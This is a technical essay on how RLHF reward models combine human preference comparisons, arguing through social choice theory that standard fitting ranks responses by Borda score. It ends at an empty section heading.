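# Borda scoring of human preferences in AI training, and whether noisy choices justify it

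## How people's rankings become a training signal

Developers train AI chatbots partly on human opinion, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People look at several responses to the same request and say which they prefer, and the developers adjust the model to write more of what people preferred. To do this, the developers have to combine many judgments, some of them in conflict, into one score per response, which makes RLHF a kind of election. Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and collective decisions, have worked on the same problem since the eighteenth century.

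The standard method orders responses much as the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed ordering election candidates in 1770, by how often, on average, people prefer each one to the others. Borda's rule has known faults in elections. One possible defence of it in AI training is that people choose with some randomness, and averaging many comparisons is a sensible way to handle random error. Whether the defence works depends on how people err, whether they want the same thing, and which responses they get to compare.

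### The training pipeline

After its first round of training, a language model continues text, but not always usefully. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given a sentence to continue about who was president of the United States in 2006, it produced George W. Bush's name, followed by text about senators, online gambling law and plant breeders' rights. RLHF is one way to train such a model to answer questions. Lambert describes three steps: train the model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model.

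*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic case, OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. A contractor saw a prompt with four to nine responses and ranked them. The researchers then split each ranking into all its possible pairs, six for a ranking of four and 36 for a ranking of nine, and recorded which response in each pair ranked higher. They did this for about 33,000 prompts, and weighted the pairs so that a long ranking counted for no more than a short one.

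The reward model is itself a language model, with its last layer replaced so that it reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r. Training pushes the number for the preferred response above the number for the rejected one. For each pair the penalty is

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The loss is about 0.13 if the reward model scores the preferred response 2 points above the other, and about 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. The training data records only which of two responses a person picked, not how good either one is in absolute terms.

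In the last step the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left to run freely, this would exploit the reward model's mistakes, so developers hold the language model close to a frozen copy of itself from before this stage, the reference model. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, over responses the trained model writes, of the logarithm of how many times likelier the trained model makes a response than the reference model does. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. The quantity to maximise is then

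average reward − λ × KL divergence,

where a larger λ means a shorter leash. (Many papers write this weight as β, a letter that also stands for something quite different in models of human choice.)

Some developers use direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. Others ask raters how strongly they prefer one response, on a scale of up to eight steps, although Lambert observes that developers commonly discard the strength and keep only which response was preferred. As of 2026, RLHF is one of several training stages, and AI models supply some of the comparisons that people used to make. Lambert notes that nobody outside the companies knows the mix for the latest models.

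### A model of noisy choice

When two of InstructGPT's contractors judged the same pair of responses, they agreed 72.6% of the time. Any theory of such data must explain why the same pair can get different answers.

The account behind the loss function above is a random utility model. Each response x has a utility u(x) for the rater, a number for how good it is in that rater's eyes. When the rater compares x with y, a random error disturbs each utility, and the rater picks whichever total comes out larger. Different assumptions about the error give different formulas. One particular bell-like error distribution, the Gumbel distribution, gives the Bradley–Terry model, the usual choice in RLHF according to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*:

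P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))).

The inverse temperature β measures how closely a rater's choices follow utilities. If response x has a utility 1 unit higher than response y, a rater with β = 1 picks x with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. That probability is about 95% with β = 3 and 50% with β = 0.

Choices alone cannot separate β from the scale of the utilities. A careful rater who sees a small difference in utility and a careless rater who sees a big one choose with the same probabilities if β times the difference is the same for both. Adding a constant to every utility also leaves these probabilities unchanged. So even under ideal conditions, a reward model recovers β times u, plus an arbitrary constant.

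The Plackett–Luce model extends this to whole rankings. The rater picks a first choice, selecting each response with probability proportional to e^(βu), then picks a second from the rest in the same way, and so on. With utilities 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, the best response comes first with probability 0.665, and the second-best then beats the worst with probability 0.731, so the rater gives the correct order only 49% of the time. With two responses, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

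### Counting points and counting pairs

The Borda count turns voters' rankings into points. With m options, each voter's last choice gets 0 points, the next one up gets 1, and so on, up to m − 1 for the first choice. The option with the most points in total wins.

Suppose five raters rank three responses. Three rank them A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. Response A gets 2 points from each of the first three raters and none from the other two, for a total of 6. B gets 1 point from each of the first three and 2 from each of the other two, for a total of 7. C gets 2 points in total, so B wins.

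One can also ignore the rankings and count raters' choices between pairs of responses. The win rate of one response over another is the share of choices between the two that favour the first.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 | 7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 | 2 |

The last two columns must agree, because a rater who ranks a response k places above the bottom gives it k points and prefers it to exactly k other responses. The points a response gets from one ranking therefore equal the pairwise contests it wins in that ranking, and the totals over all raters are equal too. Here each response takes part in ten contests (five raters, two rivals), so dividing its points by ten gives its average win rate. InstructGPT's method of splitting rankings into pairs therefore preserves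 Borda's points, whether or not anyone intended it to.

A response's pairwise Borda score is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another response drawn from the comparison set. This score still makes sense when raters are noisy and have no fixed ranking to award points from. It gives the same order as Borda's points as long as all pairs are weighted equally.

In the first row of the table, A beats both B and C by three to two. An option that beats every other option in one-on-one majority contests is called a Condorcet winner, after Borda's contemporary the Marquis de Condorcet. So A is the Condorcet winner, while B is the Borda winner on the same five rankings. The Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many of these contests they win, also puts A first, with two wins to B's one and C's none.

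B wins under Borda because C is among the options. All five raters prefer B to C, which outweighs B's narrow loss to A. Much of the argument over Borda is about whether B's large win over C should help it rank above A.

A Condorcet winner may not exist. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives a 23-voter example in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Three reasonable voting rules, applied to those same ballots, produce rankings with three different winners.

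The same conflict arises in fitting a reward model. If the model were fitted only to comparisons of A and B, the gap between their scores would be the logarithm of the odds, log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, and the same is true of A and C. But because everyone prefers B to C, the best fit for that pair alone is a gap as large as possible. No three scores can put A slightly above both B and C while putting B far above C. The fitted scores are therefore a compromise, and with ample data on every pair they put the responses in Borda order, B then A then C. Halpern and colleagues point out that if the developers first reduce each pair to its majority verdict, they get the Copeland order instead.

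*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) describes the limits of the comparison with elections. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and voting theory often assumes that every voter ranks all of them. In RLHF the possible responses are endless, each rater sees only a handful, and few raters see any given response. The reward model must also score responses that no rater has seen. The example of five raters above is simpler than real preference data, where most of the possible judgments are missing.

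### Borda and Condorcet

*On elections by ballot*, a memoir that Borda dated to 1770 and the Paris Academy of Sciences printed in 1784, criticizes ordinary elections, in which each voter names one candidate. In its example, 21 electors choose among three candidates. Eight vote for A, seven for B and six for C, so A wins, even though the other 13 electors all rank A last. Borda compared B and C, who split the majority's vote, to two athletes who exhaust each other and then lose to a weaker third. He proposed having electors rank all the candidates instead. With two points for first place, one for second and zero for last, C wins with 26 points, followed by B with 21 and A with 16.

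Borda scoring gives the step from third place to second the same value as the step from second to first. Borda's reason was that when an elector ranks B between A and C, we have no grounds for placing B nearer to one than to the other. This is a rather weak argument because it relies on our ignorance of how strongly the elector prefers each candidate. An elector who much prefers A and barely distinguishes B from C submits the same ballot as one who likes A and B almost equally and strongly dislikes C. Borda also argued, as a matter of fairness, that a given place must be worth the same on every ballot because electors are equals.

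Borda also proved that his points match the total of pairwise votes, and he recommended rankings simply because holding a separate election for every pair would take too long. Barnett notes in *The French Connection* that Borda did not mention that his winner, C, also beat each rival head to head, by 13 votes to 8. C had the most points and also beat every rival, so Borda's example does not force a choice between those two criteria.

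In his *Essai* of 1785, Condorcet treated voting as a problem of probability. He supposed that the question before the voters has a correct answer, and that each voter ranks any two candidates correctly with some fixed probability greater than one half. The task is then to find the outcome that best explains the votes. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, credit him with solving the cases of two and three candidates. According to a history published by the Mathematical Association of America, he concluded that pairwise comparison was the method most likely to produce correct results.

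Éric Brian, introducing a journal issue on the history of social mathematics, warns that some writers have imagined a dialogue or even a controversy between Borda and Condorcet. The Academy tried Borda's count in its own elections in the late 1790s. According to the biographical note *Jean-Charles de Borda*, it gave the count up within about two years, apparently under Bonaparte's influence.

### Two readings of a vote

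Condorcet's assumption that there is a correct answer matters more here than his preferred method of counting. Conitzer and Sandholm describe two views of voting. On the first, some candidates are better than others regardless of what anyone prefers, and a vote is a noisy estimate of that quality. On the second, voters want different things, and voting is meant to find a compromise that serves them well together. *Objective Social Choice* (2020) calls the first kind of problem "objective" and the second "subjective".

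If there is one true order, either the three raters who put A first or the two who put it last have made a mistake about A. The unanimous verdict for B over C is then strong evidence about that order, the three-to-two verdict for A over B is weak evidence, and the task is to weigh them. If the five raters are instead reporting what they want, nobody has made a mistake. Three would be happiest with A, two would be worst off with it, and B is no one's last choice. The remaining question is how to treat these five people, and more data from them will not settle it.

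The votes are often consistent with either mistakes or differences in taste. InstructGPT's contractors, for example, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair has a right answer and each contractor independently finds it 84% of the time, two contractors will agree on about 73% of pairs. Two contractors picked at random will also agree on about 73% of pairs if nobody makes mistakes but tastes split 84 to 16 on every pair.

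RLHF practice mostly assumes the first reading. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues write that its methods treat human preferences as reflecting a true reward function, apart from noise. This is reasonable for some tasks, such as summarization, where a summary that gets the facts wrong is bad and a rater who misses the error has made a mistake. It is less reasonable for requests for a political opinion or a joke, where raters can disagree without any of them being mistaken.

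Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that which reading fits also depends on the raters' role. Raters may stand in for the designers, whose own judgment is then the standard. InstructGPT worked largely this way. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they chose contractors partly for their agreement with the researchers. Raters may instead supply evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold a kind of authority, as a "mini-legislature" representing the public. Disagreement is error if the target is the designers' view or a plain fact. If the target is the spread of opinion in a community, disagreement is part of what the designers set out to measure, so Coyne advises against using agreement between raters as a quality check. If raters act as a mini-legislature, Coyne thinks that deciding how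 to combine their votes requires a further moral argument.

Real raters surely do both: they differ in what they want, and each of them sometimes slips. A random utility model can hold the two together by giving every rater i a separate utility function:

P(rater i picks x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u_i(x) − u_i(y)))).

Choices vary only because of random error if all the u_i are identical, and only because of disagreement if the u_i differ and β is very large. A standard reward model drops the subscript i and fits one number per response to everybody's pooled choices, whatever mixture of error and disagreement produced them.

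## Why a standard reward model ranks responses by Borda score

In the example of the five raters, the fitted reward model ranked B first, then A, then C, which is also their order by Borda points. The two orders agree for any set of raters if the fitting meets certain conditions. No real reward model fully meets them, but the proof is short and shows what each condition is for.

### The theorem

Take one prompt and a set of possible responses to it. Let P(x over y) be the win rate of x over y in the whole population of raters. Let D be the distribution from which the developers draw responses for comparison, so that D(y) is the chance that a draw produces y. The Borda score of x is

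Borda(x) = Σ_y D(y) P(x over y),

where Σ_y means a sum over all the responses. A draw sometimes produces x itself, and that comparison counts as a tie, worth one half.

Halpern and colleagues state the theorem for an idealised reward model. Each response has its own free score, which the fitting can raise or lower without moving any other. The data are unlimited, so that the training set contains the true split of opinion on every pair (and not just the majority's verdict). Both responses in a pair are independent draws from D. If the loss then has its minimum at finite scores r, those scores satisfy

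r(x) > r(y) exactly when Borda(x) > Borda(y).

The theorem assumes nothing about how people choose. The shares P can come from careless raters, from raters who want different things, or from groups whose majority preferences form a cycle. The Bradley–Terry formula is used only to define the loss, although that loss is usually introduced as a way to estimate the utilities of people who choose by the formula. If people do choose that way, the scores recover their utilities, up to scale and a constant. Otherwise, the fitting still returns scores, and the theorem gives the order of the scores.

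### The proof

The loss is the average, over all pairs, of the penalty from the training pipeline:

L(r) = −Σ_x Σ_y D(x) D(y) P(x over y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)).

Hold every other score fixed, raise r(x) slightly, and look at a single opponent y. In the cases where raters chose x, the penalty falls at the rate 1 − σ(r(x) − r(y)). In the cases where they chose y, it rises at the rate σ(r(x) − r(y)). Weighting these by how often each happens, and writing σ for σ(r(x) − r(y)) and P for P(x over y), the net change is

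−P × (1 − σ) + (1 − P) × σ = σ − P.

This is the predicted win rate of x over y minus the actual one. Adding up over all opponents, the slope of the loss with respect to r(x) is

D(x) × Σ_y D(y) [σ(r(x) − r(y)) − P(x over y)].

At the minimum this slope must be zero for every response that D can produce. So for each x,

Σ_y D(y) σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Borda(x).

The left side is the average win rate that the reward model predicts for x, and the right side is x's actual average win rate. The fitted model gets every response's average right, even though it can be wrong about every pair.

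Let f(t) = Σ_y D(y) σ(t − r(y)) be the average win rate that the model would predict for a response with score t. Since σ is increasing, so is f. By the equation above, Borda(x) = f(r(x)) for every response x, so a response with a higher Borda score always has a higher fitted score.

The condition on sampling ensures that f is the same for every response, which the proof requires. If the developers compared x mostly with strong responses and y mostly with weak ones, x and y would each have their own f, and the response with the lower win rate could get the higher score. The proof uses the condition of free scores one step earlier, where the slope must be zero for each response separately. In a neural network, changing one response's score also changes others, so only certain combinations of these slopes must be zero.

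The loss can also have no minimum. If everyone prefers x to everything else, raising r(x) always lowers the loss, so the best score for x is infinite. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, quote a condition from the mathematician Lester Ford that rules this out. However the items are divided into two groups, some item in the second must have beaten some item in the first at least once. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, avoid the problem by adding a small penalty on the squares of the scores. The penalty guarantees a single finite minimum and doesn't change the ranking as long as all pairs are equally likely.

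### Fitting the five raters

Three of the five raters rank the responses A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. Only differences between scores matter, so A's score can be set to 0. The best fit then gives B about 0.31 and C about −1.24.

| Pair | Share of raters | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| B over C | 1.00 | 0.82 |

All three predictions are off by about 18 percentage points, and the model wrongly predicts that a majority prefers B to A. But each response's errors cancel when averaged. The model predicts that A wins 42% of its contests with B and 78% of its contests with C, which averages to 60%, exactly A's real win rate. The same calculation gives 70% for B and 20% for C, which are also their real win rates.

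More data from the same raters would not correct the mistake about A and B. Hamilton and colleagues explain that each item's total number of wins is a sufficient statistic in a Bradley–Terry fit, so once the number of comparisons on each pair is fixed, only the totals affect the scores. If we reverse three of the choices made by the five raters, one where A beat B, one where B beat C and one where C beat A, each response loses one win and gains one, so the totals and the scores stay the same. But the new counts match a different group, in which two raters rank A, B, C, two rank B, A, C, and one ranks C, B, A. In that group B beats A by three to two and is the Condorcet winner.

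The two groups produce the same reward scores. A reward model fitted to either group ranks B above A, although most of the first group prefers A.

### The order and the gaps

The theorem fixes the order of the reward scores, but their spacing depends on the logistic curve. Suppose a response's rivals all have reward scores close to 0. Raising its average win rate from 50% to 60% then takes about 0.4 points of reward, while raising it from 89% to 99% takes about 2.5, roughly six times as much for the same gain in Borda score. A gap in reward is therefore a risky measure of how much more people like one response than another.

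Only the logistic curve, which Bradley–Terry uses, guarantees Borda's order. Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber proved in 1963 that, among models where the chance of winning depends on a difference in scores, Bradley–Terry is the only one whose maximum-likelihood ranking always matches the ranking by total wins. With the logistic curve, as in the proof above, the slope for each pair simplifies to the predicted rate minus the actual rate. Any other curve leaves an extra factor that varies from pair to pair, so some wins count for more than others. The main alternative, the psychologist Louis Thurstone's model, assumes normally distributed random errors. Its ranking can therefore differ from Borda's, although Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually give very similar fits.

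We can also derive the same scores without any theory of choice. Suppose we know only how many contests each response won, and want to predict a probability for every pair. Many sets of predictions fit those totals. Hamilton and colleagues credit Robert Henery and Harry Joe with showing, in the 1980s, that the Bradley–Terry predictions are the set with the greatest entropy, which is roughly the set that assumes least beyond the totals. On this view, a reward model fills in pairwise predictions from Borda scores.

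In *Fraction-like ratings from preferential voting*, Camps, Mora and Saumell (2010) describe a committee of 18 that must divide a budget among four items. Ten members rank item a first. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the committee's rankings, and scaling the strengths to add up to 1, gives b the largest share, 0.387, and a only 0.303. Item b collects 36 pairwise votes to a's 32 because nobody ranks b last, while six members rank a last and two rank it third. Camps and colleagues consider this result a defect, and adjust the vote table before fitting so that the majority's choice comes out ahead.

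### From chess tournaments to chatbots

The theorem goes back to Zermelo's *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory*, published in German in 1929 (English edition 2001). Chess players were usually ranked by games won. Zermelo wrote that this works well when every player meets every other equally often, but fails completely when a tournament breaks off early and some have played more games than others. He instead gave each player a strength and looked for the strengths that make the actual results most probable. His formula for the chance of winning is now known as the Bradley-Terry model.

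According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928* (which dates Zermelo's paper a year earlier), Zermelo also proved that in a balanced tournament the fitted strengths rank the players in the same order as their total scores. This is the Borda theorem applied to chess. For Zermelo, it meant that his new method agreed with total scores wherever ranking by total score worked. He designed the method for unbalanced tournaments, where the two rankings can disagree.

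Hardly anyone noticed Zermelo's work. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same model in 1952, and Ford proved the result about balanced tournaments again in 1957, apparently unaware of Zermelo, Bradley or Terry. Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009) made the link to voting in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*. Halpern and colleagues credit them with the version closest to the theorem above, and add that the earlier authors assumed the Bradley–Terry model was true of the players, which the algebra does not require.

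### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the result for RLHF in 2023. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' choices but is not part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, the date, the instructions the rater was following, or the passing lapses and moods that make a person choose inconsistently.

Formally, they let the utility u(x, z) depend on the response x and on a hidden variable z. Given z, the choice is certain: the rater picks whichever response has the higher utility, or tosses a coin if they are equal. All the variation in the data comes from variation in z, so

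P(x over y) = the probability, over z, that u(x, z) > u(y, z), with ties counting one half.

This setup describes disagreement between raters if z is the rater's identity, and noise if z is a fresh random error on each utility. If those errors are normally distributed, it is Thurstone's model. The theorem depends only on P, so it covers both cases, and the reward model applies the same rule to lapses of attention as to differences in values.

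They tested this in a simulation where the alternatives are the numbers from 0 to 1 and z is a coin flip. An alternative a below 0.8 has utility a however the coin lands. An alternative a of 0.8 or more has utility 2a on heads and 0 on tails. The average utility of every alternative a is therefore a, so 1 has the highest average.

The Borda scores are quite different. An alternative just below 0.8 beats nearly all the other safe ones and beats the risky ones on tails, so it scores almost 0.9. The alternative 1 beats everything on heads, but on tails it loses to the safe alternatives and ties with the risky ones, so it scores 0.55, the same as a safe alternative worth 0.45. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the learned utilities closely followed the Borda scores and departed from average utility. The simulation nearly meets the theorem's conditions, so this result mainly checks the algebra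 and provides little evidence about chatbots.

Their second study used real data from Anthropic, in which raters judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. When a reward model is trained on both sets, the criterion is hidden context. The researchers gave reward models pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful, and counted how often each model scored the harmful response higher. The rate was 52.4% after training on the helpfulness data, 3.7% after the harmlessness data and 25.1% after both. The rate for combined training fits the theory, but many other ways of averaging the two criteria would also give a rate between the other two.

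### Splitting rankings into pairs

A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs. InstructGPT's researchers used all of them, which statisticians call full rank breaking. If the K responses are independent draws from the same language model, the two responses in each pair are too, so the sampling condition holds.

The pairs from one ranking are not independent, though, because a rater who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C. This doesn't affect the Borda order, because the theorem involves only average win rates. But the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses contain less information than 36 separate judgments would.

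Someone who believes in a true set of utilities will want estimates that not only order the responses correctly but also approach the true utilities as the data grow, a property called consistency. If raters follow the Plackett–Luce model, full breaking of complete rankings into pairs gives consistent estimates. Each pair, taken alone, then follows Bradley–Terry, so, as *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023) explains, one can treat the pairs as Bradley–Terry data by ignoring the dependence among them. Camps and colleagues derive the same equations by choosing the strengths so that each option's expected rank under the model equals its average rank in the data.

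Keeping only some of the pairs from a ranking can make the estimates inconsistent. Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, proved exactly which selections are consistent under Plackett–Luce. Each place in the ranking has a set of comparisons between the response in that place and every response ranked below it. A consistent selection can use the sets for any places and give them different weights, but it must include all of a set or none of it. This is because, under the model, the rater builds a ranking by repeatedly picking a favourite from the remaining responses, and each set records one such pick.

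For example, take three responses with utilities 2, 1 and 0, and β = 1. In a direct comparison, raters prefer the best to the worst 88% of the time. If the developers keep only the comparisons between each rater's first choice and the other two, the best still beats the worst in 88% of the comparisons between them. If they keep only those between each rater's last choice and the other two, the figure rises to 93%, and more data does not correct it. Under this model, developers can therefore safely ask raters to name the best response, but asking for the worst exaggerates the preference unless the fitting allows for it. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) warns more generally that, with partial rankings, extracting every available pair and weighting them all equally leaves an error that persists even with infinite data.

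### Direct preference optimization

DPO has no separate reward model, but its loss has the same form. In place of r(x) it uses

λ log(π(x) / π_ref(x)),

where π(x) is the probability that the trained model gives response x, π_ref(x) is the reference model's probability, and λ is the weight on the KL penalty. The probabilities must add up to 1, but this costs nothing, because adding a constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged. If the model can give each response any probability, DPO therefore finds the same scores r as before, and

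π(x) / π_ref(x) = e^(r(x)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ratio rises with r, and r rises with the Borda score. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, state this result for DPO, and Halpern and colleagues give the same formula for a model trained against a separate reward model. Shirali and colleagues also point to a related method, identity preference optimization, that uses the Borda score itself as its objective.

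The ratio is not proportional to the Borda score, although Stanford's *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online textbook, states as a theorem that it is. The chapter's derivation ends by equating an average predicted win rate with the Borda score. This is the condition from the proof above, and it implies only that the ratio and the Borda score rank responses in the same order. The chapter also assumes a correctly specified Bradley–Terry model, which the result does not need.

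The difference is large in practice. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C each a probability of one third, and the five raters supply the comparisons.

| | B | A | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the ratio were proportional to the Borda score | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| DPO with λ = 1 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| DPO with λ = 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | less than 0.000001 |

The textbook's rule is a fair approximation when λ = 1. When λ = 0.1, B becomes 21 times as likely as A, even though B's win rate is only 70% to A's 60% and three of the five raters prefer A.

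## When a trained reward model departs from the Borda order

The Borda theorem assumes a reward model that can score each response independently and is fitted to the true split of opinion on pairs drawn evenly from one distribution. In practice, developers always use models whose scores depend on one another, sometimes record majority verdicts instead of splits, and collect judgments on only a few of the possible pairs. Each of these differences can change the order of the scores.

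### Majority labels

Suppose the developers ask several raters about each pair and keep only the majority's verdict. Every win rate in the training data is then 1 or 0, and the proof goes through with these numbers in place of the true ones. A response's average win rate becomes the share of its rivals that it beats by majority vote, so the reward model ranks responses by the Copeland rule. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove this and recommend majority labels as a deliberate change to RLHF. In the example of the five raters, the winner changes from B to A. (A never loses in the majority labels, so the fit needs the small penalty on squared scores.)

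*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) likens reward-model training in general to finding Copeland winners, but the comparison holds only for training on majority labels. Sources differ on how common majority labels are. Halpern and colleagues write that many prominent systems take a majority vote and disregard disagreement as noise, while Xiao and colleagues write that each pair usually gets a single label because a second would double the cost.

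Xiao and colleagues argue that collecting one label per pair also leads to the Copeland order. Each win rate is then 1 or 0, and the single label is trivially the majority of the recorded labels for that pair. On this view, standard RLHF already picks the Condorcet winner on many public datasets, which would help explain why it works so well.

The algebra is right, but when each pair has only one label, the majority is a single rater's choice. Suppose the developers send each of the three pairs to one of the five raters, picked at random each time. A, the Condorcet winner among the five, beats both rivals in the resulting labels, and so comes first, with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. B comes first with probability 40%. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three scores are equal, even though every rater prefers B to C.

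On average over many such datasets, A wins 60% of its contests, B 70% and C 20%, which are their Borda scores, because a single label from a random rater favours x over y with probability equal to x's win rate against y. A reward model trains on thousands of prompts, and to the extent that it treats similar prompts alike, it averages their single labels and moves back towards the Borda order.

The claim holds for the population, and not just for the recorded labels, only if the label on each pair matches what most people would say. That requires people to agree almost unanimously or developers to ask enough raters about each pair. The table below gives the average win rates in the labels when developers label each pair by majority vote among several raters, drawn at random from a large population that splits the way the five do.

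| Raters per pair | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Very many | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

B still wins with three raters per pair, but A wins with five. Identifying the majority's choice 95% of the time on a 60–40 split would take about 65 raters. Xiao and colleagues themselves call the good behaviour of single labels "largely incidental", a by-product of labelling budgets. If a prompt has only two responses, the dispute doesn't matter, because the response with the higher Borda score is also the majority's choice.

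### Limited reward models

A reward model has to score responses that nobody has judged, so it can't give each response a free score. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest alternative, in which the score is a weighted sum of features:

r(x) = θ₁φ₁(x) + θ₂φ₂(x) + …

The features φ might be the numbers that a language model computes just before its last layer. The fitting holds them fixed and adjusts only the weights θ, which all responses share. The slope of the loss must now be zero for each weight, where before it had to be zero for each response:

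Σ_x Σ_y D(x) D(y) [σ(r(x) − r(y)) − P(x over y)] × [φ_k(x) − φ_k(y)] = 0, for every feature k.

Suppose that φ_k is 1 for responses with a bulleted list and 0 for the rest. The condition then means that the model correctly predicts the average rate at which responses with lists beat responses without them. The model gets one such average right for each feature, but it can still be wrong about the average win rate of any particular response. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) build on a similar feature-weighted average in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They show that if people's utilities are also linear in the features, this average determines how well a model's choices serve each person.

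Borda scoring never reverses a unanimous preference. If every rater ranks x above y, then in every ranking x beats y and everything y beats, so x has the higher average score. Ge and colleagues proved that a linear reward model can reverse such a preference. A version of their example with concrete numbers has six responses with two features each, say detail and clarity. Three fifths of the raters value detail and clarity equally, and the other two fifths care only about brevity.

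| Response | Detail, clarity | Utility to three fifths | Utility to two fifths | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 2, 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.54 |
| K′ | 1.99, 1 | 2.99 | −1.99 | 0.54 |
| L | 1, 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.28 |
| L′ | 0.99, 1 | 1.99 | −0.99 | 0.28 |
| M′ | −0.01, 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.002 |
| M | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone prefers M′ to M, but the fitted model scores M′ lower. Its weights are about 0.26 for detail and 0.02 for clarity. Raters split 60–40 on each of the twelve pairs that compare different letters, and the best fit has nearly equal steps in score from M to L and from L to K. K and L differ only in detail, while L and M differ in both features, so equal steps leave almost no weight for clarity. The one unanimous pair, M and M′, could correct this, but its effect on the weights is proportional to the difference in features, the last factor in the condition above. M and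 M′ differ by only 0.01 and 0.02, while the other pairs differ by 1 or 2. With free scores, the fitting could raise M′ above M without changing any other score.

This is a very small error. If the near-copies differed from their originals by ten times as much, the fit would put M′ above M. But the theorem isn't specific to the logistic curve. It covers essentially every convex loss that developers would consider, including the hinge loss. (The published proof contains a wrong parameter value, which Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, say can be corrected.)

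Majority labels only partly help. Ge and colleagues show that with such labels a linear model returns the majority's order whenever one exists and some set of weights can produce it. When no weights can, the model's ranking must contradict some majorities, and the labels don't record whether a majority was 51% or 100%. Ge and colleagues also prove that no linear rule based only on majority preferences can guarantee a ranking that follows every unanimous preference.

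Ge and colleagues propose their own rule, leximax Copeland subject to PO. PO stands for Pareto optimality, economists' term for respecting unanimous preferences. The rule ranks responses from the top down. First place goes to the response with the highest Copeland score among those that some set of weights can put first while keeping every unanimous pair in order. Second place goes to the highest-scoring remaining response that can come second, given the first, and so on. Each check is a small linear program, and the number of checks grows with the square of the number of responses. In the example, the rule returns the majority's order, with M′ above M. Using the rule requires knowing which preferences are unanimous, which developers could only estimate from a sample of raters. Ge and colleagues present the rule as a theoretical result and don't claim that it outperforms current RLHF.

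Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that the failure persists in reward models more complex than linear ones. They prove it for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. Their counterexamples grow with the model, from 8 responses for polynomials of degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. Each of these models therefore fails on some dataset, but the result doesn't show how often a large network fails on ordinary data.

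Hollender and Kraiczy attribute the failure to a limit on the size of the weights. When raters disagree, training penalises large gaps in score, which keeps the weights small. The fitting then prioritises the comparisons that are most common or have the largest differences in features. A direct cap on the weights can have the same effect even with a single rater. For linear rewards, the model does follow unanimous preferences in an idealised case where the feature differences cover all directions evenly and have equal length, although it can still overrule majorities.

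Large groups of raters will rarely agree completely, so it is unclear how much unanimity matters. Hollender and Kraiczy partly concede this and apply their results to systems that judge responses by a few written principles, with each principle as a voter. In such a system, a response could be more helpful and less toxic than another and still get a lower reward. Nasipuri and colleagues tested a linear method designed to reduce violations of unanimous and majority preferences. On a dataset that records the choices of each human annotator, it produced about 16% fewer violations than a linear Bradley–Terry fit, so most violations remained.

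### Sparse comparisons

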